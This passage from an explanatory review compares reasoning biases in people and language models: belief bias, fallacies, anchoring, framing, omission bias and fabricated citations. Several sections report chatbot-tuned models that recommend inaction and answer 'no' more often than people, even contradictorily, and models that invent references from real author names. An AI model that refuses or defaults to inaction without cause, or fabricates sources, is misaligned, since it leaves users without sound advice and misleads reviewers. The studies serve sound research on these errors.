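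The format of a question can also create a difference between people and models that has little to do with knowledge. The cultural questions list several possible answers and ask whether each is true. Usually exactly one is, though the format allows more. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. Some raters may have known more about the cultures, but others may just have expected a single right answer, as in most quizzes, and that expectation would not help them review an essay.

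Results also depend on which people are tested. By majority vote, Xu and colleagues' raters correctly answered 44.3% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while GPT-5-mini correctly answered 68.2%. A physicist who reviews the model's physics should do much better than those raters and might make quite different mistakes. The students in Liu and colleagues' data were still learning the subjects they were tested on, so wrong answers that were popular among them may be rare among their teachers.

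The figures for Sonnet come from committees of three, but an employer usually has one person check each document. A single unassisted rater was right on 60.2% of the cultural questions on average, compared with 71.0% for a committee, and on 71.2% of the facts to look up, compared with 80.4%. Voting removes mistakes that only one of the three makes and keeps those that two or three share. One reviewer will therefore usually make more errors than a committee, but a smaller share of them will be errors that most other people make.

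## Why do believable conclusions mislead both people and models?

Belief bias leads people to call an argument valid when they already believe its conclusion, and language models make a similar error. Experimenters can change what an argument is about while keeping its logical form, so this is one of the few shared errors whose cause they can isolate.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A valid argument can reach a false conclusion from a false premise, and an invalid one can reach a true conclusion by luck. Most experiments use syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) gives an example of each combination.

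| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk |
| Invalid | All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects |

Every statement in the argument about roses is true, and many readers will see nothing wrong with it. The flaw is obvious in the argument about mice, which has the same form.

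### Belief bias in people

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students one argument of each kind, embedded in short passages about current affairs. They told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true, and to answer yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. In one passage, no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which nearly everyone believes. (If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world, both premises could still be true.)

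When the conclusion was believable, 92% of the students accepted it, whether or not it followed from the premises. When it was unbelievable, 46% accepted the valid argument and 8% accepted the invalid one. So they were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27% of the time when they conflicted.

The students then explained their answers. Of the 22 who accepted the invalid argument with a believable conclusion, only 6 mentioned both relevant premises. For the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 6 of the 11 who accepted it mentioned both, compared with 2 of the 13 who rejected it. Evans and colleagues suspected that the students made up some of these explanations afterwards to justify their answers.

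Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations for why logic matters more when the conclusion is unbelievable, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. According to the first, selective scrutiny, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they don't believe it. According to the second, misinterpreted necessity, people don't fully understand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so they fall back on belief when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion. Selective scrutiny fits the identical 92% figures well. Misinterpreted necessity explains why students accepted the invalid argument about cigarettes, but not why more than half rejected a valid argument, since the premises of that argument proved its conclusion.

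Newer theories assume that people have both a quick response based on belief and a slower one based on analysis. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* argues that the two run in parallel, and that people need extra time to resolve any conflict they notice.

### People and models on the same problems

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison of people and models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. A content effect is any change in reasoning performance caused by what a problem is about, and belief bias is one kind. The researchers wrote new problems, so that models couldn't have memorised them, and gave them to 985 people in the UK and five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2.

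The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". People and models nearly always chose the completion that followed logically, and content had no significant effect on accuracy. In the second task, judging syllogisms, people and all five models did better when logic and belief agreed. Like the students in 1983, they tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises.

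The third task was the Wason selection task, in which four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone who sees D, F, 3 and 7 must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 breaks the rule. In earlier studies, people did much better when the cards showed drinks and ages and the rule was that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older.

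Lampinen and colleagues' participants did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. Models also did better on realistic rules, though for two of the five models the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. The models were generally more accurate than people, and when they chose the wrong cards, their choices often differed from people's.

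Lampinen and colleagues also compared accuracy problem by problem. On the first two tasks, models tended to fail on the problems that people got wrong more often, even among problems of the same kind. Models were also less confident in their answers to problems that took people longer. These correlations were statistically significant, but significance doesn't measure the size of the overlap, and the models are now old.

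### How belief gets into a model's judgement

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found a likely mechanism by examining models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They gave ten open models syllogisms to call valid or invalid and single statements to call true or false. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations for "invalid" answers from the average for "valid" ones. The result can be pictured as an arrow from "invalid" to "valid". They calculated a second arrow, from "false" to "true", in the same way.

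The validity and truth arrows pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models studied most closely. For two unrelated distinctions, such as harmful versus harmless, the similarity to the validity arrow was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the truth arrow to a model's activations as it judged an argument could change its verdict from invalid to valid. Models whose arrows were more similar also tended to have larger content effects.

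To measure the effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared accuracy $A$ on the four kinds of argument:

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, believable}} - A_{\text{valid, unbelievable}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, unbelievable}} - A_{\text{invalid, believable}})\right]$$

The content effect is 0 if belief makes no difference and 1 if belief alone decides the answer. The table gives the share of arguments that each group or model accepted as valid. The models' acceptance rates come from their accuracies, and the students' content effect is calculated from the 1983 results. The students and the models judged different arguments, so only large differences between them are informative.

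| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 1983 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, answering directly | 100% | 60.9% | 32.5% | 2.0% | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | 98.7% | 93.1% | 13.4% | 0% | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B, answering directly | 97.3% | 60.9% | 9.2% | 2.9% | 0.213 |
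| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 95.3% | 92.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.014 |

The students' largest error was accepting invalid arguments for things they believed, while the models' largest error when answering directly was rejecting valid arguments for things that are false. The models made both errors much less often when they wrote out their reasoning first, but the two arrows stayed about as similar to each other as before. Written reasoning seems to work around the overlap without removing it, although the researchers only looked at activations just before the verdict.

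They also tried to reduce the effect directly by changing the model's activations. They took the average difference between the activations for judging arguments and for judging single statements, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at whichever layer worked best. This lowered the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.348 to 0.072 without any written reasoning, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model must therefore have made new errors on arguments where logic and belief agree. Its accuracy on those was about 99% before, and the published figures imply about 86% afterwards. This shift in errors could still help a reviewer, because a bad argument is easier to notice when its conclusion is absurd.

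It is less clear why models and people make the same errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that most valid arguments in training text also have true premises, so models see few valid arguments for false conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy people's faulty inferences, or may rely on believability because it helps them predict text that is mostly believable. Deciding between these explanations would require the kind of pretraining experiment that Itzhak and colleagues ruled out as too expensive.

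### Which models still show the effect?

By late 2025, the best models had almost no belief bias on short syllogisms. In a December 2025 comparison, Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 arguments, half of them about invented things such as "blargs". Four, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, were less than 2 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. Twelve of the 14 did better when the two agreed, and the average gap was 10.8 points.

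The larger gaps probably overstate belief bias, because the researchers counted conclusions about made-up things such as "blargs" as unbelievable. Their totals imply that where logic and belief agree, there are 64 invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions but only 18 valid ones with believable conclusions. Where logic and belief conflict, there are 20 invalid arguments and 58 valid ones. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore be right on 78% of the first group and 26% of the second, a 52-point gap, even if belief had no effect on its answers.

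Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap at 46.9 points, came close to doing this, since it accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. That tendency alone would produce a gap of about 43 points. This problem doesn't affect the results for the four best models, because those models were right on at least 97% of the arguments in both groups.

Written reasoning does not always help weaker models. In an example from *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model had to reason step by step about an invalid argument that no birds are cows, and it called the argument a classic example of valid deduction. According to the premises, some mammals are not birds, which doesn't settle whether any birds are cows. The paper reports the same failure across many arguments where logic and belief conflict.

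Content effects also occur outside ordinary syllogisms. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) found them in arguments about what people must or may do and about what is certain or possible. Contracts and policies contain many such arguments. *DERELAB* (2026) reports a related bias in how models revise their beliefs when new evidence contradicts what they expect. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, but extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

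A current reasoning model will probably judge a short syllogism correctly when asked whether it is valid. Success on that task is weaker evidence of how well the model will judge an argument spread over three pages of a report, where some premises are unstated and nobody has asked about validity.

### Leaving the logic to a theorem prover

Another way to reduce the effect is to use the language model only to translate an argument into symbols, and let a conventional program decide whether it is valid. Several teams did this in Task 11 of the 2026 SemEval competition, one of a series of shared tests for language-processing systems. Systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, whatever their content. The other versions added irrelevant premises, eleven more languages, or both.

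Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100 on the basic English version. Their system reduces each argument to its logical form and looks it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a similar system that rewrites arguments in a standard form and applies fixed rules. The best system in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which used only small language models, scored 27.8.

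Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tested how much it matters to divide the work between a language model and a theorem prover, a program that searches for a formal proof. A version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters translated arguments into logical formulas, and the prover checked whether they were valid. The content effect in this study is in percentage points and also includes any tendency to favour one verdict, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

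| Who does what | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model translates, prover judges | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Model judges the original argument | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Model translates, then judges the formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |

The formulas in the last row still used ordinary words as labels, such as "computer". A prover treats these words as arbitrary symbols, but they could have triggered associations from the model's training. This may explain the row's surprising result, since formulas would be expected to remove the distracting content.

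The prover still depends on the translation. In one case, the model used "non-computer" as a new label, so the prover did not treat it as the opposite of "computer". Reviewers of such a system's output would do best to compare the formulas with the original sentences, since the prover has already checked the logic.

Kartáč and colleagues examined their system's 21 errors on 500 practice arguments and attributed 10 of them to wrong labels in the answer key. In one of these arguments, the premises are that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion is that all birds are flightless. The argument is valid, but it was labeled invalid. Someone with belief bias would make the same mistake, although a single example can't show what caused it.

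The competition's scores exaggerate small differences between good systems. The final score was

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{content effect})}$$

with both quantities in percentage points. Kartáč and colleagues' official entry had an accuracy of 95.3% and a content effect of 3.2, but scored only 39.1 and came 19th of 35. They calculate that even a system without any bias would show a content effect of about 2.3 if it were 98% accurate, because a few chance errors rarely fall evenly across the four kinds of argument. Its score would then be about 45.

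By one estimate, only four submissions had a content effect that chance couldn't explain. But the test had only 191 arguments, too few to detect a small bias, and the teams had designed their systems to avoid bias, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

### What a reviewer would miss

Suppose the 1983 students had checked the invalid arguments that Qwen2.5-32B accepted when it answered directly. Out of 100 invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 100 with unbelievable ones, the model accepted about 32.5 and 2, respectively. At their own rates, the students would reject 8% of those with believable conclusions and 92% of those with unbelievable ones, so they would catch about 4.4 of the model's 34.5 errors, or 13%. But they would reject half of the full set of 200, so an employer who tested them on an even mix of planted errors would expect them to catch almost four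 times as many of the model's errors as they really would.

Written reasoning lowers the number of errors from 34.5 to 13.4. All of the remaining errors have believable conclusions, so the share that students catch falls to 8%. Students still miss fewer errors in total, about 12 instead of 30.

This calculation combines two separate experiments, and the students never saw a model's verdict. Lampinen and colleagues gave people and models the same ready-made problems, while Bertolazzi and colleagues and Poddar and colleagues tested no people. None of them measured how people judge arguments written by a model. Wen and colleagues did have people judge a model's arguments about a passage, but they didn't compare believable conclusions with unbelievable ones. The claim that a reviewer will miss an invalid step to a believable conclusion is therefore a plausible inference that hasn't been tested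 directly.

Belief bias can also make a reviewer reject something correct. Suppose a chatbot tells the teacher from the first example that matching lessons to learning styles doesn't work, because pupils taught that way would learn more if it did, and trials have found no such benefit. The argument is valid, but he may look for a fault in it because he dislikes its conclusion. A catch rate wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the model made no error for him to catch.

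A reviewer can test a suspicious step by keeping its form and changing its subject, as with the roses and the mice. If the new version has true premises and a false conclusion, the form is invalid. Reading the premises first and working out what follows from them may also help. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* reports that the students in 1983 who referred to the premises first reasoned better than those who started from the conclusion. That doesn't prove that changing the reading order would help, because better reasoners may simply start with the premises.

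### When belief is a good guide

Some psychologists reply that belief bias is often reasonable, because people outside the laboratory can seldom be sure of the premises. If an argument is valid, its conclusion must be at least as probable as its premises are together:

$$P(\text{conclusion}) \geq P(\text{both premises})$$

"All mammals walk" and "whales are mammals" together imply that whales walk, so anyone who gives that conclusion a 1% chance can give at most a 1% chance to both premises being true. They should reject the first premise, even if they know nothing else about how mammals move. A reviewer who distrusts an argument because its conclusion is absurd is often right that something is wrong with it, even if the logic is valid.

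This reply may explain the habit of the students in 1983, but it doesn't excuse it, because they were told to assume that the premises were true. Lampinen and colleagues mention the similar view that content effects make reasoning faster and more accurate in familiar situations, where believable conclusions are usually true. For example, a reviewer who only wants to know whether roses are flowers still reaches the right answer by accepting a bad argument that they are.

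Judging an argument by its conclusion is a problem for a reviewer who needs the argument to check his own beliefs. Suppose the reviewer is a teacher who is 80% sure that learning styles matter, and he reads an invalid argument in their favour. The argument gives him no new evidence, so he should still be 80% sure. If he thinks the argument is good because he agrees with its conclusion, and then becomes 90% sure, he has counted his own belief twice. The same happens if a model accepted the argument because the belief is common in its training text. Prior belief is a useful guide where the reviewer is well informed, but it fails on the misconceptions he shares with the model.

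Users don't always want strict logic either. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners* (2026) compares models on arguments where formal validity and everyday acceptability differ. Reasoning models tended to judge by formal validity, and other models by everyday acceptability. People often leave out a premise that everyone takes for granted, so a reasoning model may reject an argument that its reader would rightly accept. When a model rejects an argument this way, a reviewer should check whether adding the missing premise would make it valid.

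## Which other reasoning and judgement biases do models share with people?

An argument can mislead people even when they have no opinion about its conclusion. In one problem, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. In one set of data, 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. They were wrong, because John could have the queen and someone else the jack, while Sally has a king and Mary has no ace. Belief bias can't explain the mistake, which comes from the form of the argument, because nobody has prior beliefs about Mary's cards.

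### Dropping an alternative too early

Under the erotetic theory of reasoning (from the Greek for questioning), people make this mistake because they settle questions too quickly. According to *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023), they treat the first premise as a question about which of two situations they are in, and the second premise as the answer. Sally's king matches the first situation, so they drop the second and conclude from the first that there is an ace. To avoid the mistake, they would first have to ask another question, such as whether Sally could also have a king in the second situation.

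The same procedure often works. If people hear that a hand with an ace also has a king, and that this hand has an ace, they rule out the case without an ace and correctly conclude that it has a king. The theory therefore predicts that a program that learns to imitate sound everyday reasoning will also learn the fallacies, even from text that contains few of them.

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested three OpenAI models on 61 problems in March 2023, looking for fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts. GPT-3 answered 56% of the problems correctly, committed a predicted fallacy on 18%, and made other errors on 26%. For GPT-4, the figures were 64%, 34% and 2%. GPT-4 was right more often, but nearly all of its mistakes were ones that the theory expects of people. However, many of the problems were famous ones from psychology, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

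Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used a program to generate 383 new problems, each with a fallacy that the theory predicts. They set the problems in invented worlds, such as an alchemist's laboratory where cosmic dust may or may not be "transmuting", and ended each one by asking what, if anything, followed. They gave the problems to 38 models and measured each model's general ability by its Chatbot Arena rating.

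Among higher-rated models, a larger share of the errors were predicted fallacies (ρ = 0.360, p = 0.0265). But accuracy, which averaged 40.6%, was practically unrelated to rating (r = 0.004).

A rank correlation of 0.36 is modest, accounting for only about 13% of the variation in rank. Richardson and colleagues also found no significant trend in fallacies as a share of all answers, so there is no good evidence that someone reviewing a higher-rated model would see more fallacies. Because the study compares existing models that differ in many ways, it can't show what causes the correlation. The researchers mention two possible causes. Developers may train stronger models on more human reasoning, including fallacies, or RLHF may make models reason alike.

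They also limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of thinking, which may have hurt the performance of some. Even so, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, seems to have avoided the fallacies almost entirely. The published test statistics imply that it committed about 2 on the whole set, compared with about 25 for GPT-4.5 and 110 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Current reasoning models may well avoid the fallacies too, but the study is too old to include any.

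The theory also predicts that the order of the premises matters. Someone who first hears that Sally has a king has no question yet for that fact to answer, and people do fall for such arguments less often in that order. Reversing the premises removed 20% of the fallacies made by Google's Gemma 3 27B and 65% of those made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reduction was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. These percentages seem to count the fallacies that disappeared without subtracting any new ones, so ordinary variation between runs could explain part of the drop. Still, there is no harm in a reviewer reading the specific facts before the alternatives.

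### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull that a number exerts on a later estimate, even when it is irrelevant. In a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median estimates were 25% and 45%. Researchers often divide the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

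$$\frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} \approx 0.36$$

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchor did.

Early models showed anchoring bias too. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports a median shift of about 7 percentage points in six small models such as GPT-2, compared with 20 points in the classic experiment. The paper describes this comparison as loose because the human figure comes from a single question.

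Newer models still show anchoring. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, for six biases. Each model made 30 short management decisions, five for each bias, with and without an irrelevant detail. Only the anchors moved the models' answers in the direction typical of people. The decisions came from a collection of 30,000 tests that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) built for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*.

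Raising the thinking limit did not reduce anchoring in Kraishan's tests, but the models hardly used the extra thinking. GPT-5.1 used under 120 tokens whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku averaged 620 at most, so the result may not hold for a model that works on a problem for several minutes. Telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five decisions, although with so few items the reduction was not quite significant (p = 0.057).

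How strongly an anchor affects a model depends on what the model knows. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and found an anchoring index of exactly zero for established facts, but near-total anchoring for the quantities of invented commodities. Bose compares these results with a human index of about 0.49, so the model was less anchored than people on established facts and more anchored on invented commodities. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding that models resist anchors when they are confident and give way when they are unsure, whether or not they are right.

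Researchers can also reach different conclusions about a bias depending on how they set up the test. To illustrate this, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists 2,430 ways to run one anchoring test by varying the model, the question, the wording and the treatment of extreme answers. A single anchoring score for language models as a group would therefore mean little.

Reviewers can miss anchoring in a model's answer when they have read the same brief as the model. Suppose a brief mentions a supplier's first quote of £90,000 for work that is worth £50,000. If the quote pulls both of them halfway, the model estimates £70,000, and the reviewer approves it because he would have said the same. A reviewer who writes down his own estimate before seeing the quote can compare the model's answer with a figure the quote didn't influence. The model's figure can also anchor the reviewer,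 even if the brief contains no numbers.

### Framing, sunk costs and trick questions

People often choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. In another problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. When the options described lives saved, 72% of participants preferred saving 200 for certain to a gamble, but only 22% chose the same certain outcome when it was worded as 400 people dying.

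Recent models don't reliably share people's framing bias. In Kraishan's tests, changing the frame moved all seven models in the opposite direction from people. Bose found a human-like framing effect in gpt-oss-120B only when the model was told in the prompt what the experiment was about. Kraishan also cites another group's earlier finding that two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models.

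The evidence on sunk costs is similar. People tend to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but gpt-oss-120B showed no such tendency. Kraishan's models leaned the other way on a related bias, escalation of commitment, though five decisions are too few for a reliable result.

A model whose bias runs opposite to people's is still influenced by an irrelevant detail. But a human reviewer should notice its errors more easily, because the same detail pushes the reviewer in the other direction. For example, a manager who is reluctant to abandon a project will carefully check a recommendation to drop it. Neither study had people review the models' decisions, so this is an inference.

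Trick problems have an intuitive but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10p, although it costs 5p. Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023, according to Kraishan, that such errors appeared in earlier GPT models but weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. But the bat-and-ball problem and its solution are all over the web, so a model's right answer to it is poor evidence of how the model handles a new problem.

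### Preferring to do nothing, and saying no

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports this bias in people and a stronger one in models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments. In the first experiment, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

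The models also had a bias towards the word "no", which people lacked. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias may answer no when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether the person should stay on the call rather than help, which is contradictory.

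A reviewer normally sees only one of the two answers, and either is defensible by itself. To detect the bias, the reviewer would have to ask the model the question again the other way round, because reading the one answer more carefully won't reveal it.

The biases seem linked to chatbot tuning. In the last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the pretrained version and one tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier concluded that training the model to behave as the company and its users wanted had caused the biases. Raters could easily reward such a bias without noticing, because they too see one answer at a time.

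Tuning may only have brought out a tendency already in the pretrained model. This seemed to happen in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, though they studied different biases and a different kind of tuning.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence, using two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can put it down painlessly. The friend will do so only if the driver tells him to in the first version, and unless the driver stops him in the second. A driver who does nothing in both versions lets the deer suffer in one and die in the other, so no view about what is best for the deer can explain both choices. The table gives results for seven of the eight models.

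| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Within the same family, larger models showed less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the least, but it often recommended acting in both versions, which is just as inconsistent. The rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which models playing different moral philosophers disagreed. The average rate of inaction in both versions was 30% on these dilemmas, compared with about 17% on a random sample of all their dilemmas. Doing nothing always meant answering "no", so the measure can't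 separate omission bias from the bias towards "no".

Reasoning models may be more willing to act. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one. The reasoning model o1-mini said yes 99.2% of the time and GPT-4o 41.5%. When the only way to save the group was to push a man off a footbridge, the figures were 40.1% and 0%. Each dilemma had only one version, so the gap could equally reflect a weaker omission bias or a different view of the outcomes.

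Neither of these studies compares its models with people, so it is unclear whether current models still exceed the human bias. Some older comparisons may also be unreliable. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' choices could shift when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

### Do models' forecasting errors spread to people?

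Forecasting can be used to test whether people pick up a bias from models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a yes answer to each of 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had already been resolved, so the models may have known some of the answers from training, but excluding the questions where this seemed most likely hardly changed the results.

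Spiro calculated each model's errors as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), then correlated the errors for each pair of models. The average correlation was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively one forecaster with some noise, and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1–0.3 according to earlier research.

The figure of 0.77 is less striking than it looks, because both errors contain the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, where half the questions resolve yes. Their predictions $p$ have nothing in common, but the shared outcome $o$ gives their errors a correlation of

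$$\frac{\text{Var}(o)}{\text{Var}(o) + \text{Var}(p)} = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.083} = 0.75$$

The models did much better than random numbers, so 0.75 is not the right baseline for them. But a correlation near 0.77 can arise without shared misjudgement, and a fair comparison would need forecasts from individual people on the same questions. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

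Spiro tested whether the errors had spread by looking at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions (r = 0.20), but they also moved towards what eventually happened. After allowing for that, Spiro found that the movement towards the models' predictions was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

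That is weak evidence that nothing spread. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The predictions also came from newer models than the one people could consult in early 2023. Metaculus users were far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. When people in Shi and colleagues' comparison could see a model's suggestions as they worked, their errors did become much more like the model's.

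Spiro also compared the topics on which the crowd and the models were too optimistic. Before ChatGPT's launch, their errors followed a similar pattern across five topics (r = 0.87), and both were about 25 points too high on technology. If people already made these errors, the models may have learned them from human text. However, the correlation is based on only five topics and falls to about 0.55 without technology. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but with so few topics that change could be due to chance.

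### Has the model seen the experiment before?

Training text contains many descriptions of the best-known psychology experiments, often with their results. A model may therefore avoid a bias on a famous problem because it has learned the right answer, or show the bias because it has learned how participants usually respond.

Bose tested this with Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of human participants go along with them. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt presented the experiment as a routine task. When the prompt called it a replication of Asch's experiment, the model conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes giving the correct answer before overriding it. It conformed 39.2% of the time when invented strings of symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed under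 either description.

In the labelled version, gpt-oss-120B may have been playing the role the prompt described. A researcher who ran only that version would have concluded that the model gives in to social pressure far more than people do. Most of Bose's other results come from this one model, so they show how a test can mislead rather than how models behave in general.

Memorisation is a less convincing explanation for the erotetic fallacies, because Richardson and colleagues generated new problems about imaginary substances. It can't easily explain anchoring on invented quantities either. But memorisation is a serious objection to conclusions drawn from the original bat-and-ball, disease and trolley problems.

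### The same answer for different reasons

A model can give a typically human answer without reaching it the way a person would. Bose points out that when a model has no prior information about a commodity, the anchor is its only information about the quantity, so relying on it may be reasonable. People, by contrast, let a wheel of fortune influence their estimates even though they know it is random. Richardson and colleagues also do not claim that models reason by the steps in the erotetic theory.

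The cause of a model's error hardly matters to a reviewer checking one document. If he would also conclude that Mary has an ace, he will approve the model's answer however the model arrived at it. The cause matters more to someone trying to predict or prevent the next error, because a remedy that works for people may fail for a model.

Psychologists have long advised people to consider the opposite of their first judgement. Lee and colleagues tested this remedy by having models give a tentative answer, argue against it and then answer again, but omission bias increased on average. It fell when the models stated a moral principle before answering, although some of the change came from models that now acted in both versions. The researchers suspect that once a model has committed to inaction, its later reasoning tends to justify that choice.

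## Why do fabricated citations and details get past experts?

People also make most of the errors described so far, but hardly anyone would invent an article, complete with coauthors and page numbers, and cite it in their own work. Yet experts regularly approve papers in which a language model appears to have done this. Such citations are fabrications, as are quotations, numbers and other details that a model has made up.

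### How a model puts a reference together

Without a search tool, a model writes a reference the way it writes everything else, by choosing likely words one after another. According to *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), it combines names, technical terms and journals that often occur together in a field's literature. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist can therefore consist of real names, terms and journals.

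Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. One answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and another "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". Both are believable titles for a computer science dissertation. The chatbots also gave three different universities and three different years, and none got the title or the year right.

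The same pattern appears in a reference from a paper on reconstructing nutrient levels in surface ocean water, which was accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The table is based on notes by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. GPTZero makes software for detecting AI-written text and false references.

| Part | In the reference | What a search finds |
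|---|---|---|
| Authors | Étienne Pardoux and Alexander Yu Veretennikov | Real authors who have often published together on the Poisson equation |
| Title | "Poisson equation for multiscale diffusions" | None of their publications has this title |
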